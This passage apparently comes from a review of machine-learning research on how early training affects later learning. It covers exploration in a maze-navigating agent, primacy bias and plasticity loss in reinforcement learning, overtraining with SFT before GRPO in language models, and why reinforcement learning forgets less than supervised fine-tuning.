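Unlike those two studies, *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (Shilova, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) varied how much an agent explored. The agent moved through a simulated version of the branching maze that Rosenberg and colleagues built for mice, and learned to predict its next position and the chance of finding water there. It normally chose the moves it expected to reduce its uncertainty most. At each of these exploratory steps, it had a probability p of switching to reward-seeking, which lasted until it reached the water. It then had to explore for at least seven steps.

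Agents that never sought reward learned the maze's transitions most accurately, and accuracy fell as p rose. Agents reached the water fastest at intermediate values of p, between about 0.025 and 0.05. These agents explored for an average of 20 to 40 steps before switching to seeking reward, not counting the seven compulsory steps. Agents that never sought reward knew the maze but had no reason to return to the water. When p was too high, agents relied on poor estimates of where the water was and rarely saw enough of the maze to correct them.

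The researchers also examined the list of numbers with which the network represented each coming move. In agents that explored more, these lists followed the layout of the maze more closely in three ways:

- Along a run through the maze, they changed in order of distance from the entrance.
- Moves towards the entrance and moves away from it formed separate groups.
- A run in one direction traced a more direct path. If each of four steps changes the representation by 1 unit and the last is 4 units from the first, the path is straight. If it is only 2 units away, the path is twice as long as it needs to be.

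The researchers changed p and kept the network, maze and training method fixed, so p caused these differences between agents. They then trained the same network on the recorded paths of real mice. Paths from mice that had spread their visits more evenly produced more orderly representations, but this is a correlation, since nobody controlled where the mice went. The study did not record the animals' brain activity.

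An orderly representation might help an agent adapt, but the experiment did not test this because the water never moved. The agents also alternated between exploring and seeking reward throughout training, so the result favours continuing to explore over exploring only at the start.

Mantiuk and colleagues came closer to testing adaptation by training Dreamer agents on intrinsic reward alone, then testing them on the task reward in similar grids with new layouts. Agents that had sought novelty or information did best in predictable environments, while those that had sought empowerment did best in random ones. What an agent learns from exploring therefore depends on its intrinsic reward as well as how widely it explores.

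### When early training makes later learning harder

An early stage can also leave a network less able to learn. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) showed this with a simulated four-legged robot. The agent took 100 steps, updated its networks 100,000 times on the data from those steps, and then trained as usual, with one update per step. It had not recovered after almost a million more steps.

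In a second experiment, an agent that made nine updates per step performed badly. The researchers gave its stored experience to a new agent with fresh networks, which quickly approached the best possible performance. The first agent had collected good enough data, but its networks could no longer learn from them.

The researchers therefore reset some or all of each network's layers at regular intervals and kept the stored experience. Across a set of robot-control tasks, this raised a typical score from 501 to 656 with joint readings as input and from 569 to 762 with images. Deleting the stored experience at each reset badly hurt performance. Because these results come from interventions, they are strong evidence of harm. The harm came from too many updates on too little early data rather than from exploration, since the agents had the task reward from the start. An exploration stage carries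 the same risk if it trains a network heavily before the agent has seen much. In that case, it may be worth keeping the data but resetting the weights.

A network that has become harder to train has lost plasticity. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, found the same problem in language models. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics solutions for either 2 or 32 passes, then applied identical GRPO training. They also partly restored the overtrained model before GRPO by averaging its weights with the original ones and resetting the neurons that contributed most to its overconfidence. The scores are averages over eight tests:

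| Starting point | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 passes of SFT | 9.1 | 17.0 |
| 32 passes of SFT | 10.0 | 14.9 |
| 32 passes, partly restored | 5.4 | 17.5 |

The model that scored best before GRPO finished last, and the one that scored worst finished first. Averaging the weights alone reached 17.0. The overtrained model's entropy had fallen to 0.024, compared with 0.184 after two passes, and its weights had also moved much further from the original. Because the restoration reduced both problems, the experiment shows that the damage is reversible but not which change caused it. Results were mixed on customer-service tasks, where a different overtrained model did worse on retail requests (70.3 compared with 78.3 per cent) but better on airline requests (19.9 compared with 16.1).

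Thirty-two passes is extreme, but the finding suggests that SPA's gain from extra passes of SFT may not continue indefinitely, and that scores before reward training may not show when to stop. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) finds that increasing model size delays the loss of plasticity, with diminishing returns, but does not prevent it.

Early training can also make a model learn faster later. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) trained pairs of identical small models on a game where they answered A or B twice in a row. One copy usually earned a reward for answering B and then A. The other copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Both then learned a new game. The copy whose answers had affected its rewards improved by 4 points more on average, and it learned faster in all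 eight pairs.

Copies that had no reward training in the first game later learned about as fast as the twins, so the difference came mostly from a benefit to one copy rather than harm to the other. But part of the gap could have arisen because the two copies had practised different answers. Schulz therefore ran a second experiment in which both copies trained on the same prewritten answers and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on the answers. That copy again learned a new task faster.

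This is clear causal evidence that two training histories with the same actions and total reward can have different effects on a model's ability to learn. The copies in the second experiment did not choose their own answers, so the benefit came from consequences that followed from actions, not from self-generated experience. However, the early training did use reward, and the models and games were very small.

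### Forgetting during fine-tuning

A model can keep its ability to learn and still lose what it knew. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities much better than SFT, even when both did equally well on the new task. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from the original model's, measured by KL divergence. If the original model gives two answers equal probability, a shift to 60 and 40 per cent gives a divergence of 0.02, while a shift to 99 and 1 per cent gives 0.64. Many policies can solve a task, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original model.

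*Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes reinforcement learning's advantage over SFT mainly to the source of the training text. Reinforcement learning trains a model on text it has just produced, which is already likely under its current policy, while SFT usually trains it on text from another source. Even correct demonstrations can cause forgetting. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model to show that when demonstrations also teach a particular style, learning it can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks.

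Even when an agent collects its own experience, it produces only the actions, and the environment generates the text that follows. Next-state SFT therefore still trains the model on text from another source, so these findings support self-collected experience less strongly than they first appear to. RWML instead rewards the model's own predictions, which could explain why it caused less forgetting than SFT in ALFWorld.

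A small policy change also went with better results in the ActObs experiment. Of the three larger agents trained with ordinary GRPO, the ActObs agent moved least from its starting policy during reward training and solved the most tasks, while the agent that learned output first moved furthest. The experiment did not control how far each agent moved, so this is only a correlation, and it rests on three agents.
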